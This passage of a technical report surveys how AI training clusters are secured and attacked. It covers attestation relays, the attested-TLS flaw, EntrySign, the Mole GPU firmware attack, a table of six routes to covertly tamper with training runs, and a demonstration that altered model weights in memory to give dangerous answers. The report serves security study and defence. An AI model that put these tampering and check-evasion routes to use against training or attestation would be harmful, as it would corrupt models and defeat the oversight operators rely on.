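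### What could tie a report to the right machine

| Binding | What it would stop | Does combined CPU and GPU attestation include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Old reports | Yes |
| Session key | Reports from a machine at the other end of a different connection | Possible in the CPU report, but absent from the GPU results |
| Identity of the confidential VM | Reports from a GPU that serves another VM | Absent from the GPU results |
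| Physical location | Reports from machines outside the approved buildings | Only from some cloud providers, and only for the CPU |

The last column is based mainly on Intel's combined attestation service. The service collects separate evidence from the CPU and the GPU, checks the CPU evidence itself, sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia to be checked, and combines the two verdicts in one signed result. In Intel's sample result, each GPU has an entry with the nonce, a unique device identifier, version numbers and the outcome of each check. No field identifies the VM or the encryption keys it shares with the GPU. According to Intel's description, the GPU can be in a remote server.

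The software inside the VM therefore links the two verdicts. Intel accepts this dependence and describes GPU attestation without CPU attestation as incomplete. In GPU-only mode, Intel's client software generates the nonce itself, so someone who controls the machine could probably submit an old report with its old nonce.

To stop a relay, the GPU would have to add something of its own to the report it signs, such as a hash of the session key it has agreed with the VM. An honest VM could then reject a report from a GPU it shares no key with. Adding the VM's identity to the nonce would not stop a relay, because B's GPU signs whatever nonce it receives.

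But this fails once the attacker can forge CPU reports. The attacker's software could open a genuine session with B's GPU, obtain a correctly bound report, and then run the customer's workload on A anyway. The customer relies on the VM to use the GPU it has checked, but the only evidence about the VM is the forged CPU report.

Checking a machine's location is a better defence against a stolen key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the operator of a group of servers sign a certificate for each CPU's unique identifier, which the customer compares with the identifier in the attestation evidence. Intel's certificates tie a stolen key to the chip it came from, so a forged report carries that chip's identifier. The check will therefore fail unless the attacker broke into a machine the operator had certified. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar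 scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own processors.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second chip, the TPM, a small security chip in many servers that signs measurements of the host's software. The design checks that the TPM and the confidential VM are on the same physical machine, and relies on the cloud provider to certify the TPM. It also detects changes to the host's software, but it is slower and adds another chip that an attacker might break.

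### The 2026 flaw in attested TLS

Another relay attack targets the connection between the customer and the confidential VM. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. During its opening handshake, the two computers agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so the customer knows a particular confidential VM is at the other end.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attestation fails to guarantee this when the report is part of the handshake. The researchers used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They list seven ways to bind the report to the connection, including a nonce, the server's public key and combinations of the two, and found that all seven allowed relays.

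The attacker first steals the private key that a genuine VM uses for its handshakes. When a customer connects, the attacker intercepts the connection, opens another one to the genuine VM and passes along the customer's nonce. The VM returns a valid report that contains the nonce and the VM's public key. The attacker forwards this report and uses the stolen key to complete the handshake with the customer, who then encrypts the data with keys that the attacker also has.

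The fix relies on the two connections having different shared secrets. Suppose the customer and the attacker share the secret 9, while the attacker and the VM share 4. If the VM requests its report after the handshake and includes a value derived from the shared secret, the report will contain a value derived from 4. The customer expects one derived from 9, so it rejects the report. Sardar and colleagues recommend that all developers move to this "post-handshake" attestation.

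*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead uses a report containing a hash of the server's half of the key exchange, which is new for each connection. An attacker with only the stolen handshake key would not know the secret behind that half.

#### How serious it is

SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covered the research in July 2026. It said attackers could silently redirect connections but did not mention that they must first steal a key. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) states this requirement and rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, with high attack complexity. An attacker might get the key through a software bug or poor random numbers, so physical access is not always necessary.

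Part of the confusion comes from a related attack. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that an attacker can divert a customer to a different server from the intended one. Sakurai argues that this is harmless if the second server is also a genuine confidential VM with the right software and the attacker has no physical access to it. An attacker who does have physical access can use TEE.fail to steal the data.

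Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with much lower scores for other attacks on confidential computing, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. But comparing scores understates the severity of at least one other attack. TEE.fail's effects are at least as severe, but it has no score because the manufacturers do not count it as a vulnerability.

The flaw is in the protocols that connect a customer to a VM, not in Nvidia's GPU reports. It matters to GPU customers because they often receive the verdict on a GPU over such a connection. The procedure that CENSUS used on Google's cloud ties the CPU report to a nonce and the server's certificate, much like one of the seven failed methods. The procedure would probably fail too if someone stole the certificate's private key.

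#### How vendors answered

The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. The responses since then have varied:

| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived its vulnerable implementation in July |
| Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July, but its product was still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
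| Privasys | Moved to post-handshake attestation in September |
| Meta | Its system was still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |

In July, engineers also withdrew their draft of an internet standard for attested TLS. The Meta system is Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. According to a talk abstract for *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits had missed the attack.

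OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk for Cocos AI, such as updating firmware, but no complete workaround. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, focus on making the key harder to steal by using a protected layer beneath the VM's operating system. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing products, so it has an interest in defending them, but the fix supports its argument because post-handshake attestation works with the same hardware.

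### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel responded to TEE.fail by keeping to its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

A software update cannot fix the encryption because it is built into the CPU. Intel's older consumer processors resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped this variation on servers to support up to 1 TB.

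Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer knows that the machine is in a secure building. But the reports contain no evidence of where the machine is, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, and whether this matters depends on who owns the building.

#### A company training in its own building

This company knows where its servers are and can keep a list of their CPU and GPU identifiers. If the verifier requests a report from a particular GPU, only that GPU's key can sign it, so an attacker can't substitute another GPU's report, even with a forged CPU report. To get around the list, the attacker would have to keep the listed GPU running genuine firmware somewhere and secretly run the workload on an extra GPU, which is much harder to hide in a well-managed cluster.

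The remaining threat is an insider or a supplier. A technician with administrator rights and a short time alone with a server could attach an interposer, and the stolen key would belong to a machine on the company's list. Someone could also have extracted the key before delivery. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's attestation identity when a server arrives, which Intel processors support. To prevent extraction after that, the company needs guards, locks and cameras, which it can choose for itself and a cloud customer cannot.

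TEE.fail is also irrelevant to a company that trains with confidential mode off. An administrator can already read that host's memory without an interposer.

#### A company renting from a cloud

A tenant relies on the provider's physical security, which is substantial at a large provider. The Ritual employee writes that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and expects an interposer attack there to leave traces or witnesses. Flashbots, a blockchain research group, notes that customers also have a contract and can sue. A random outsider is therefore unlikely to succeed, but the tenant still has to trust the provider, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

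The provider may not need physical access either. At start-up, the host gives a VM tables that describe the VM's hardware. These tables can contain code, which the VM's operating system runs with access to the VM's private memory. According to the same post, researchers have demonstrated an attack that uses such code on AMD's confidential VMs, and Google did not publish signed reference values for these tables. If so, a tenant would have no official values to check the tables against.

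Tenants also have to check that their VM is running in the provider's data center. Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate that shows this. Google's TDX reports had no equivalent signature when the Ritual employee wrote the post. Google publishes its VMs' start-up firmware, so someone could run the same file on a computer at home and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on the problem.

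The risk is greater with smaller hosting companies and resellers. According to the post, OVH and OpenMetal, which rent out whole servers, offered no signed proof of ownership. They could now offer it, because Intel ships its ownership endorsements with its attestation software. A tenant could ask for these endorsements, and also for a signed list of the GPUs' identifiers, because the schemes described above certify only the CPU.

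## AMD, Google and the shared Caliptra design

AMD's Instinct GPUs and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are the main alternatives to Nvidia's hardware for training large models. Outsiders know less about how these chips check their firmware than about how Nvidia's do. AMD and Google, along with Microsoft and Nvidia, also back Caliptra, a shared root of trust whose design is public.

### Instinct GPUs and TPUs

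AMD's GPUs contain a security processor that checks AMD's signature on the firmware of the GPU's other small processors before loading it. One of these is the Micro Engine Scheduler, which decides what the GPU works on next. According to *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), AMD documents this scheduler but does not allow modified firmware on it. Owners of AMD's Instinct accelerators, much like Nvidia owners, therefore have to trust binaries that only the vendor can replace.

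It is harder to say what an Instinct GPU can prove to a remote customer. AMD (2026) promised "advanced security" when it launched its MI400 series, but that phrase is too vague to compare these GPUs with an H100. A buyer would need to know which code the security processor measures, whether fuses block old versions, and whether the GPU signs a report that the customer can check.

Google mostly rents out its TPUs, so hobbyists cannot buy old ones cheaply and attack them the way they attacked the CMP 170HX. This makes attacks less likely but also means fewer outsiders test the design. Google builds its own security chip, Titan, into its servers to check the first firmware they run at startup. Its Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs and uses remote attestation to connect a user's device to a protected part of the cloud.

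That attestation could show which software runs on the servers without covering the firmware inside the TPUs. For it to cover that firmware, each TPU would have to sign its own measurements, or a trusted chip beside the TPU would have to check the firmware and report the result. It is unclear whether Google uses either method.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a small security processor that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip, such as a CPU, GPU or storage controller. The four companies started the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware, now maintains it.

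The first version of Caliptra recorded measurements and gave a chip an identity, but left secure boot to the manufacturer. Version 2.0, released in April 2025, added secure boot, according to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* (2025).

A manufacturer can still choose to use only the older functions. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, calls this passive mode. In this mode, the chip's own boot ROM starts the firmware and Caliptra stores the measurements. In subsystem mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and also authorises the other firmware. A "Caliptra" label therefore doesn't show that Caliptra would stop altered GPU firmware from running, because in passive mode that depends on the manufacturer's own code.

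#### What the boot ROM checks

Caliptra's own firmware has two parts, a "first mutable code" (FMC), like the one on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and a larger runtime program. The ROM specification, also titled CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes how the boot ROM checks them:

1. The firmware file contains lists of hashes of the vendor's public keys. The ROM hashes these lists and compares the result with a value in the chip's fuses.
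2. It checks the key that signed this file against the lists, and confirms that no fuse has revoked it.
3. It verifies the signatures on the file's header.
4. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each program. The ROM uses these to check the rest of the file.
5. It compares the runtime program's security version with the minimum in the fuses.

In the first step, the chip decides whether to trust a key that arrives with the firmware. Public descriptions of Nvidia's FSP don't explain how it makes this decision.

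The vendor signs only the header, but the signature also protects the table and the firmware it covers. If an attacker changes one byte of the FMC, its hash no longer matches the one in the table. Correcting the table changes the table's own hash, which then no longer matches the one in the header, and correcting the header invalidates the signature.

The fuses also let the vendor recover from a stolen key. The vendor can have up to four ordinary elliptic-curve keys and revoke one by burning a fuse. The header carries a second signature, designed to withstand quantum computers, with its own list of keys. But a vendor can burn another fuse that turns off the version check, so not every chip with Caliptra is protected against rollback.

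Both the vendor and the chip's owner sign Caliptra's firmware. If the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra will not start firmware that lacks the owner's signature, so a thief with only the vendor's key could not replace it. These fuses are optional. Without them, Caliptra accepts the owner key in the firmware file and reports which key it found, so someone has to check the report.

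#### A new key at each step

As it boots, Caliptra derives a series of keys using a standard method called DICE. Each step mixes the previous step's secret with something new, usually the hash of the next program. In this example, addition again stands for the mixing function, the chip's secret is 20, the FMC's hash is 4 and the runtime program's hash is 6. The last column shows the same chip after someone has altered the FMC, changing its hash to 7.

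| Key | What goes into it | Genuine FMC | Altered FMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The chip's secret | 20 | 20 |
| Owner's identity | A random value from the owner, here 5 | 25 | 25 |
| FMC key | The FMC's hash and the chip's debug settings | 29 | 32 |
| Runtime key | The runtime program's hash | 35 | 38 |

Each key signs a certificate for the next one, and the last two certificates also list the measurements. The altered chip cannot produce the genuine chip's last two keys, and its certificates list a hash of 7. The debug settings also affect the keys, which would reveal an open debug mode like those described in several of Nvidia's security notices. The table leaves these settings out of the sums.

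The FMC passes on the runtime secret, 35, but not its own secret, 29. An attacker who exploits a bug in the runtime program could therefore get 35 but not 29. When the vendor fixes the bug, the program's hash changes, perhaps to 8, and the new runtime secret is 29 + 8 = 37. The attacker could work out 37 from 35 in this example because addition is reversible, but a real chip prevents this by using an irreversible function.

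The owner's random value protects against someone who copied the chip's secret before delivery, for example at the factory. The owner burns the value into one of two fuse slots when the chip arrives and registers the resulting identity. This registration needs a trustworthy connection, because a thief with the original secret could sign a false identity.

Caliptra's attestation depends on accurate measurements. In passive mode, the rest of the chip hashes its own firmware and sends the results to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure in that entry. If a flaw in a GPU's own boot ROM let altered firmware report the hash of the genuine firmware, Caliptra would sign that hash.

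#### What outsiders can inspect

CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's hardware design, firmware, tests and test results. The complete design has about 1.6 million logic gates, roughly 62 per cent of them in the cryptographic hardware and the parts that store and move keys. The design is small enough for outside firms to examine in detail. NCC Group (2023) reviewed the boot ROM, the FMC and the runtime program for Microsoft, and confirmed that the developers had correctly fixed all the problems it found by October 2023. That review came before version 1.0, so it does not cover the secure boot added later. According to Bryankel, independent firms also test later releases.

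The developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents most buffer overflows. This should help against flaws like those in Nvidia's signed code. It would not necessarily have stopped Pry's attack, because Rust cannot check the length of a copy that separate hardware makes.

A buyer can read the design but cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. The CHIPS Alliance specification excludes manufacturing, physical layout, factory testing and attacks that open the chip's package. It covers voltage glitches like Kate's but only recommends countermeasures, so protection may vary between chips.

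The GPU's main firmware can also stay secret. Caliptra would report only its hash, so a customer would have the same problem CENSUS had with Intel's and Google's code.

#### Which accelerators contain it

Support for Caliptra is easier to document than products that use it. When the project launched, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the design in chips for their data centres. Three years later, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" but named no products. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 in a named product family, but the chips in that family control and secure servers and are not AI accelerators.

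None of these sources identifies an accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. Nvidia is a founder of the project, but its H100 went on sale before Caliptra 1.0 existed, so the H100's FSP is a separate design. Work on Caliptra is continuing, and CHIPS Alliance announced several sessions on it for an industry conference in October 2026, with speakers from companies including AMD, Google and Nvidia. A buyer who wants Caliptra in an accelerator should ask for the exact model, version and mode.

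### EntrySign

Outside review is useful for finding flaws in signing schemes, including one of AMD's own. In February 2025, researchers at Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in the signature check on AMD CPUs that let them install their own microcode. Microcode is a layer of code inside the processor that controls how it carries out some instructions, and AMD fixes bugs by issuing signed updates to it. The flaw did not affect the firmware of AMD's GPUs.

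#### The wrong kind of hash

An AMD microcode update comes with a public key. The CPU hashes this key to check that it is AMD's, hashes the contents of the update, and uses the key to verify the signature. This method is sound if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

AMD used AES-CMAC for both hashes. CMAC is a message authentication code, and it is secure only against people who do not know its key. Anyone who has the key can work out a block of data to add so that the calculation gives any result they choose. The researchers explain this in a technical post quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a security mailing list thread.

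A toy version starts with a running value of 0. For each block of the file, it adds the block to the running value and keeps the last digit. It then multiplies by 3, adds the secret key, which is 4, and again keeps the last digit.

| Step | Genuine block | Running value | Attacker's block | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The attacker chooses the first two blocks freely. In the genuine file, the last step begins with 9 + 1 = 10, whose last digit is 0. The attacker's running value is 7 at that point, so a final block of 3 also gives 10. Both files have a hash of 4, so a signature on one is valid for the other. Without the key, the attacker would not know the running value was 7 and could not choose the right final block.

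Every CPU that checks updates this way needs the same key, so an attacker has to extract it from only one. AMD's key was already public. The researchers noticed that the key from an old Zen 1 processor was the example key in a document explaining CMAC from NIST, the US standards agency. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4, several generations later. The researchers had expected even a secret key to leak eventually, perhaps through a microscope image of the chip or measurements of its power use.

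With this key, the researchers could make new public keys with the same hash as AMD's and updates with the same signature as something AMD had signed.

#### What the researchers demonstrated

Their test update made RDRAND, an instruction that should return a random number, always return 4. They tested it on an EPYC server processor and a Ryzen laptop processor. They deliberately made the update harmless, according to the advisory that Solar Designer reproduced. It also set a flag that marks the number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject the 4. A real attacker could presumably leave the flag alone, and programs that relied on this instruction might then create predictable encryption keys.

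The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. The flaw was therefore most serious for confidential VMs, which are supposed to keep their data from host administrators. AMD warned that malicious microcode could remove that protection, which customers also rely on when they check their GPUs from inside a confidential VM on an AMD server.

The first advisory covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025) lists 46 affected product lines, nearly all CPUs. The only Instinct product listed is the MI300A, which combines a GPU with CPU cores. The entry describes harm to how the CPU executes instructions, so the MI300A is probably included because of its CPU cores.

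#### The fix and the lesson

Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to computer manufacturers in December. In January, ASUS mentioned the fix on a public web page before Google and AMD were ready to announce it. AMD replaced CMAC with a custom hash function and had the CPU's security processor install the new check before the main cores could load a forged update.

The fix has to come from the computer's manufacturer as a BIOS update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating system update cannot fully repair the flaw. A computer with an old BIOS also cannot load AMD's newest microcode, because that microcode uses the new signature format. Customers with recent EPYC processors can check the repair themselves, since a confidential VM's attestation report includes the relevant version number.

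AMD had received no reports of real attacks by June 2025, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). Machines without the fix remain vulnerable to the technique. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes using such machines to study AMD's microcode and write more of it.

AMD's scheme relied on an unnecessary secret. With a standard hash function, the CPU would have held no secret key for updates, and AMD's private signing key could have stayed at AMD. The Nintendo Switch had a similar weakness. Secrecy probably also helped the mistake last, because a cryptographer who read the design would have questioned the use of CMAC as a hash and might well have recognised NIST's example key. Caliptra's hash functions are public, so anyone can check that they are suitable.

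### Mole, an attack on unsigned GPU firmware

AMD's microcode check was flawed, but Lu and colleagues found a GPU that did not check its firmware at all. Their attack, Mole, targets Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. A Mali GPU contains a microcontroller that schedules work and allocates resources, and the operating system supplies its firmware.

The attack defeats a type of trusted execution environment that researchers had proposed for such GPUs. In this design, the data stays encrypted while the untrusted driver handles it. A small trusted program then decrypts it into memory that the operating system cannot read, and the GPU processes it there. To keep the trusted code to about 5,000 lines, the designers left out parts that seemed unrelated to security, including the microcontroller's firmware.

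Lu and colleagues tested this assumption with modified firmware. The firmware first wrote a recognisable value to ordinary memory when the GPU reset, which showed that the GPU ran it without verification. It could then write to protected memory too, because the protection had to allow the GPU access and treated the microcontroller as part of the GPU. Finally, the researchers made their code run whenever the GPU received a new task.

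An attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can therefore load malicious firmware, wait for the trusted program to decrypt the data, and then read it. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that Mole copied data at more than 40 MB per second and slowed the GPU very little. At that speed, copying a 1 GB model would take about 25 seconds. Mole could also change an AI model's results.

A signature check would stop the modified firmware, but adding one to these designs is awkward. The check has to be in the trusted code, because the attacker controls everything else. Lu and colleagues estimate that the firmware-related code is about 60,000 lines, twelve times the size of the existing trusted program, and adding code makes bugs more likely. Hasan proposes a framework to authenticate and attest the firmware. Arm could put the check in the hardware of future GPUs, as Nvidia did with the Falcon,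 but that would not help phones already sold.

Owners also have no easy way to tell whether their firmware is genuine. Arm does not publish the source code, and it supplies the firmware to device makers under confidentiality agreements. Some device makers post the files on GitHub, where an attacker could try to pass off a malicious copy as genuine.

Hasan writes that the problem extends to cloud accelerators, but Lu and colleagues demonstrated their attack, Mole, only on Mali GPUs. It would not work unchanged on a current Nvidia or AMD data-centre GPU, because both companies block modified firmware. Mole is still relevant to sabotage because it tampered with an AI model's output from inside the GPU, whereas Zhu and colleagues' implant used the GPU to attack the host. However, Mole altered the answers of a model that had already been trained. To corrupt training, an attacker would have to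 make changes that persisted in the weights without making the run visibly fail.

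## Six ways to tamper with a training cluster, tested against the checks

An attacker could covertly alter a training run through its GPUs in six broad ways. They could modify the VBIOS, modify the firmware images that the driver loads, load an old signed image with a known flaw, physically intercept the cards, use a stolen or compelled signing key, or control genuine firmware from a compromised host.

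The table compares these routes on three clusters. One uses Ampere A100s, and the other two use Hopper H100s. Only one of the H100 clusters verifies attestation reports, and it runs in confidential mode because no documented method clearly produces a report from an H100 in ordinary mode. "Inferred" marks a result that follows from the design or from tests on other hardware, without a published test on that GPU.

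| Route | A100s | H100s without attestation | H100s with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified VBIOS | The GPU refuses the image during flashing or at boot (inferred) | The GPU or the external root-of-trust chip refuses the image (inferred) | The same, and the measurements would not match |
| Modified image loaded by the driver | A boot ROM refuses Booter, or Booter refuses the GSP firmware | The FSP refuses the FMC, or the FMC refuses the GSP firmware | The same, and the measurements would not match |
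| Old signed image with a known flaw | Nothing blocks it unless someone has raised the version fuse (inferred) | Unclear, though Nvidia may block some downgrades | The report reveals the old version, but the operator needs a rule that rejects it |
| Intercepted card | Boot checks refuse altered code, but nothing reveals changed fuses (inferred) | The same (inferred) | The report would probably expose a counterfeit or changed fuses (inferred) |
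| Stolen or compelled signing key | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | The measurements would not match, unless the attacker can also sign manifests (inferred) |
| Compromised host | Nothing | Nothing | Encryption keeps the host out of the confidential VM, and the CPU's report can reveal altered software inside it |

### Altered firmware

Signature checks work best against altered firmware. No log from the 2023 flashing tools clearly shows a modified VBIOS getting past the check and working normally. The altered images were for GeForce cards, but Nvidia is unlikely to have dropped the check on its far more expensive data-centre GPUs. The main gap is that part of the VBIOS is unsigned.

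If an attacker alters the firmware image that the driver loads, the GPU won't start, but the operator may not recognise this as an attack because GPUs in large clusters break down regularly. A technician who reinstalls the driver to fix the problem will also destroy the evidence by replacing the altered file with the genuine one.

An attacker who can replace the driver's firmware files can usually replace the driver too, and the GPU does not measure the driver. Altered firmware is therefore an unattractive choice for someone who already controls the host. Its main advantage would be that it is harder to find.

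### Old firmware with a valid signature

On an A100 cluster, an outdated Booter is probably the most practical way into the firmware. The overflow that Pry and Krohn exploited on the mining card should work there too, whatever driver is installed, unless someone has raised the version fuse.

On an H100, an attacker would need a flaw in Hopper's own firmware and a way past whatever rollback limits Nvidia has set. Attestation would reveal the old firmware version, but a verifier would reject it only if it enforced a minimum version.

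### Cards intercepted before delivery

Someone who intercepts a shipment can tamper with a GPU without a password. The GPU still checks its firmware at boot, so changing an A100's fuses with a voltage glitch like Kate's would work better than rewriting its flash chip. This would only prepare the card for a later attack, and the attacker would still need access to the host to load malicious code.

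Altering each card also takes time. One hobbyist needed nearly 15 hours to repeat Kate's method. Practice would shorten this, but an interceptor with one night could alter a few cards, not thousands.

Replacing a card might be simpler than altering it. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips in global distribution channels among the reasons to check AI hardware as well as software. A counterfeit H100 would have no identity key with a certificate from Nvidia, so it could not sign a valid attestation report of its own. The operator of an A100 cluster has no equivalent test. The ID a card reports is weak evidence, as the second-hand V100 with another model's ID showed.

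A server's management controller, the BMC, may be a better target than its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. Eclypsium's *securing supply chains for genai models and hardware* discusses an earlier flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker run code without logging in. According to Eclypsium, a security company that sells firmware checks, attackers could use such flaws to leave a lasting backdoor in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers. The backdoor could control the server's software, including models and their training data, without altering the GPU's firmware.

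### A stolen or compelled signing key

If malicious firmware were signed with the right key, a GPU would accept it both during flashing and at boot. No one is widely known to have stolen such a key for a data-centre GPU. The closest precedent is the theft of other Nvidia keys in 2022.

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It leaked source code, employees' login details, and two code-signing certificates with their private keys, which Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other programs for Windows.

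Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it makes an exception for some older certificates to keep old drivers working. Within days, other attackers had signed malware with the stolen keys. The signed files included Mimikatz, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating break-ins that criminals also use. A valid Nvidia signature made these files look more trustworthy and could help a malicious driver load into the Windows kernel.

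The stolen keys did not let anyone sign GPU firmware. Windows checks a driver's certificate, but the GPU checks its firmware against separate keys. Most training clusters run Linux, so the certificates would have been of little use for loading a driver on them either.

Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia release firmware to remove the cryptocurrency mining limit from its RTX 30 cards. A group with the firmware keys could have signed that firmware itself, so the demand is weak evidence that Lapsus$ did not have the keys.

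Losing a firmware key would be much harder to repair. Administrators could configure Windows to reject the stolen certificates, and antivirus companies could search for files signed with them. But a boot ROM that trusts a stolen key will keep accepting firmware signed with it unless the chip's designers provided a way to revoke the key, as Caliptra's did. It is unclear whether Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a way to do this.

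A thief with the key would still need control of the host or physical access to install the firmware on the cluster. A government that compelled Nvidia to sign the firmware could avoid this by having the company include it in an ordinary driver update. It could also compel Nvidia to sign a matching manifest, which a thief with only the firmware key could not sign.

### Genuine firmware on a compromised host

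In every attack so far, the attacker tries to defeat or avoid a check on the firmware. An attacker who controls the host can instead change the model directly in memory, without altering the firmware.

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that remotely changes a model's weights. Nvidia took part in the work, according to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The Taiwanese report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes how the researchers raised the probability a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. The attack takes less than a minute, and users notice nothing.

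The attack works because operators usually verify a model's file before loading it. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this, an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the model running in memory. In the earlier toy example, the four bytes 12, 7, 30 and 5 had a hash of 4. If those bytes were weights, an attacker could change the 30 to 31 in memory after the model had loaded, and hashing the file on disk would still give 4.

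Secure boot has the same limitation. The results that 何 describes came from changed weights, which an attacker can change without altering GPU firmware. The headline of CNN's story on the research, "AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows" (Lyngaas, 2026), could give the impression that the attackers had altered the chips.

An attacker might prefer less obvious changes. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report's example of a model that writes software. A small change in memory could make the model choose unsafe components or weaken the checks on security certificates. The damage would spread into other companies' programs.

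Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access can block them. Both statements are consistent with the demonstration, which shows what an attacker with enough privilege can do, but not how easily an attacker can get that privilege. Eclypsium sells products that protect against this danger, so it has an interest in making it look large, though two independent hardware experts reportedly endorsed the findings. Eclypsium also considers other manufacturers' hardware vulnerable.

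#### How an attacker gets that far

Geller describes the host as the easiest target because it depends on so much software, including the operating system's kernel and the graphics drivers. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia published a bulletin listing 98 vulnerabilities in its display driver alone, the package that also supports its data-centre GPUs. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), Nvidia rated 63 of them high in severity and 35 medium. Some could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges or alter data. Including flaws in its software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, Nvidia disclosed 114 in all, at least one of them critical.

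The list may be long only because people are searching harder for flaws, so it doesn't prove that the driver is getting worse. But some of the 98 flaws were in firmware, so attackers can use the bulletin to guess which older signed versions might be useful in a rollback.

Two months later, attackers used a flaw in an Nvidia driver to break into South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre is run by NHN Cloud, a South Korean company, and serves around 200 institutions and companies. NHN Cloud added Nvidia's B300 GPUs there in August, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*.

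According to NHN Cloud's notice, as reported by 이 (2026) in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중*, the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used the driver flaw to enter a container, an isolated environment for running programs. NHN Cloud later found signs that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside computers. It blocked the addresses used in the attack, isolated the affected machines, reported the breach to the national internet security agency and began notifying customers. It had found no leak of personal data.

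KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that malicious code was also found on some of the centre's hypervisors, the software that runs several virtual servers on one physical machine. An attacker at that level has roughly the power of a host administrator and could read or change the memory of any virtual server that lacks hardware protection.

NHN Cloud had not named the driver, its version or the flaw by 7 December, so it is unclear whether the September update would have prevented the breach. GPU drivers do not normally accept connections from the internet, so the attacker could probably already run programs in the data centre, perhaps as a customer or through a stolen account. None of the reports mentions altered firmware or an altered model. The breach shows that an attacker can gain the access Eclypsium's method requires, but not that this attacker used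 the method.

Confidential mode is the main protection at this point, but it would not stop an attacker who got into the VM, for example through a malicious package in the training software. The GPU would still produce a correct report, and the operator could detect changes to the VM's measured software but not misuse of a program the VM was supposed to run. Someone who had stolen a CPU's attestation key could also relay a genuine GPU report from another machine.

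### From control of a GPU to a corrupted model

Taking over a GPU's firmware does not by itself let an attacker decide what a model learns. The 2026 unlocks changed speed and memory limits, but none changed the result of a calculation.

The simplest sabotage with the same privileges would be to slow down a run. An attacker could presumably slow a GPU through registers like those gpu-unlock changes. In most large runs, each GPU waits for the others at every step, so one slow GPU delays all of them. But operators measure speed constantly and would probably replace the slow GPU within hours.

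#### Attacks that changed results

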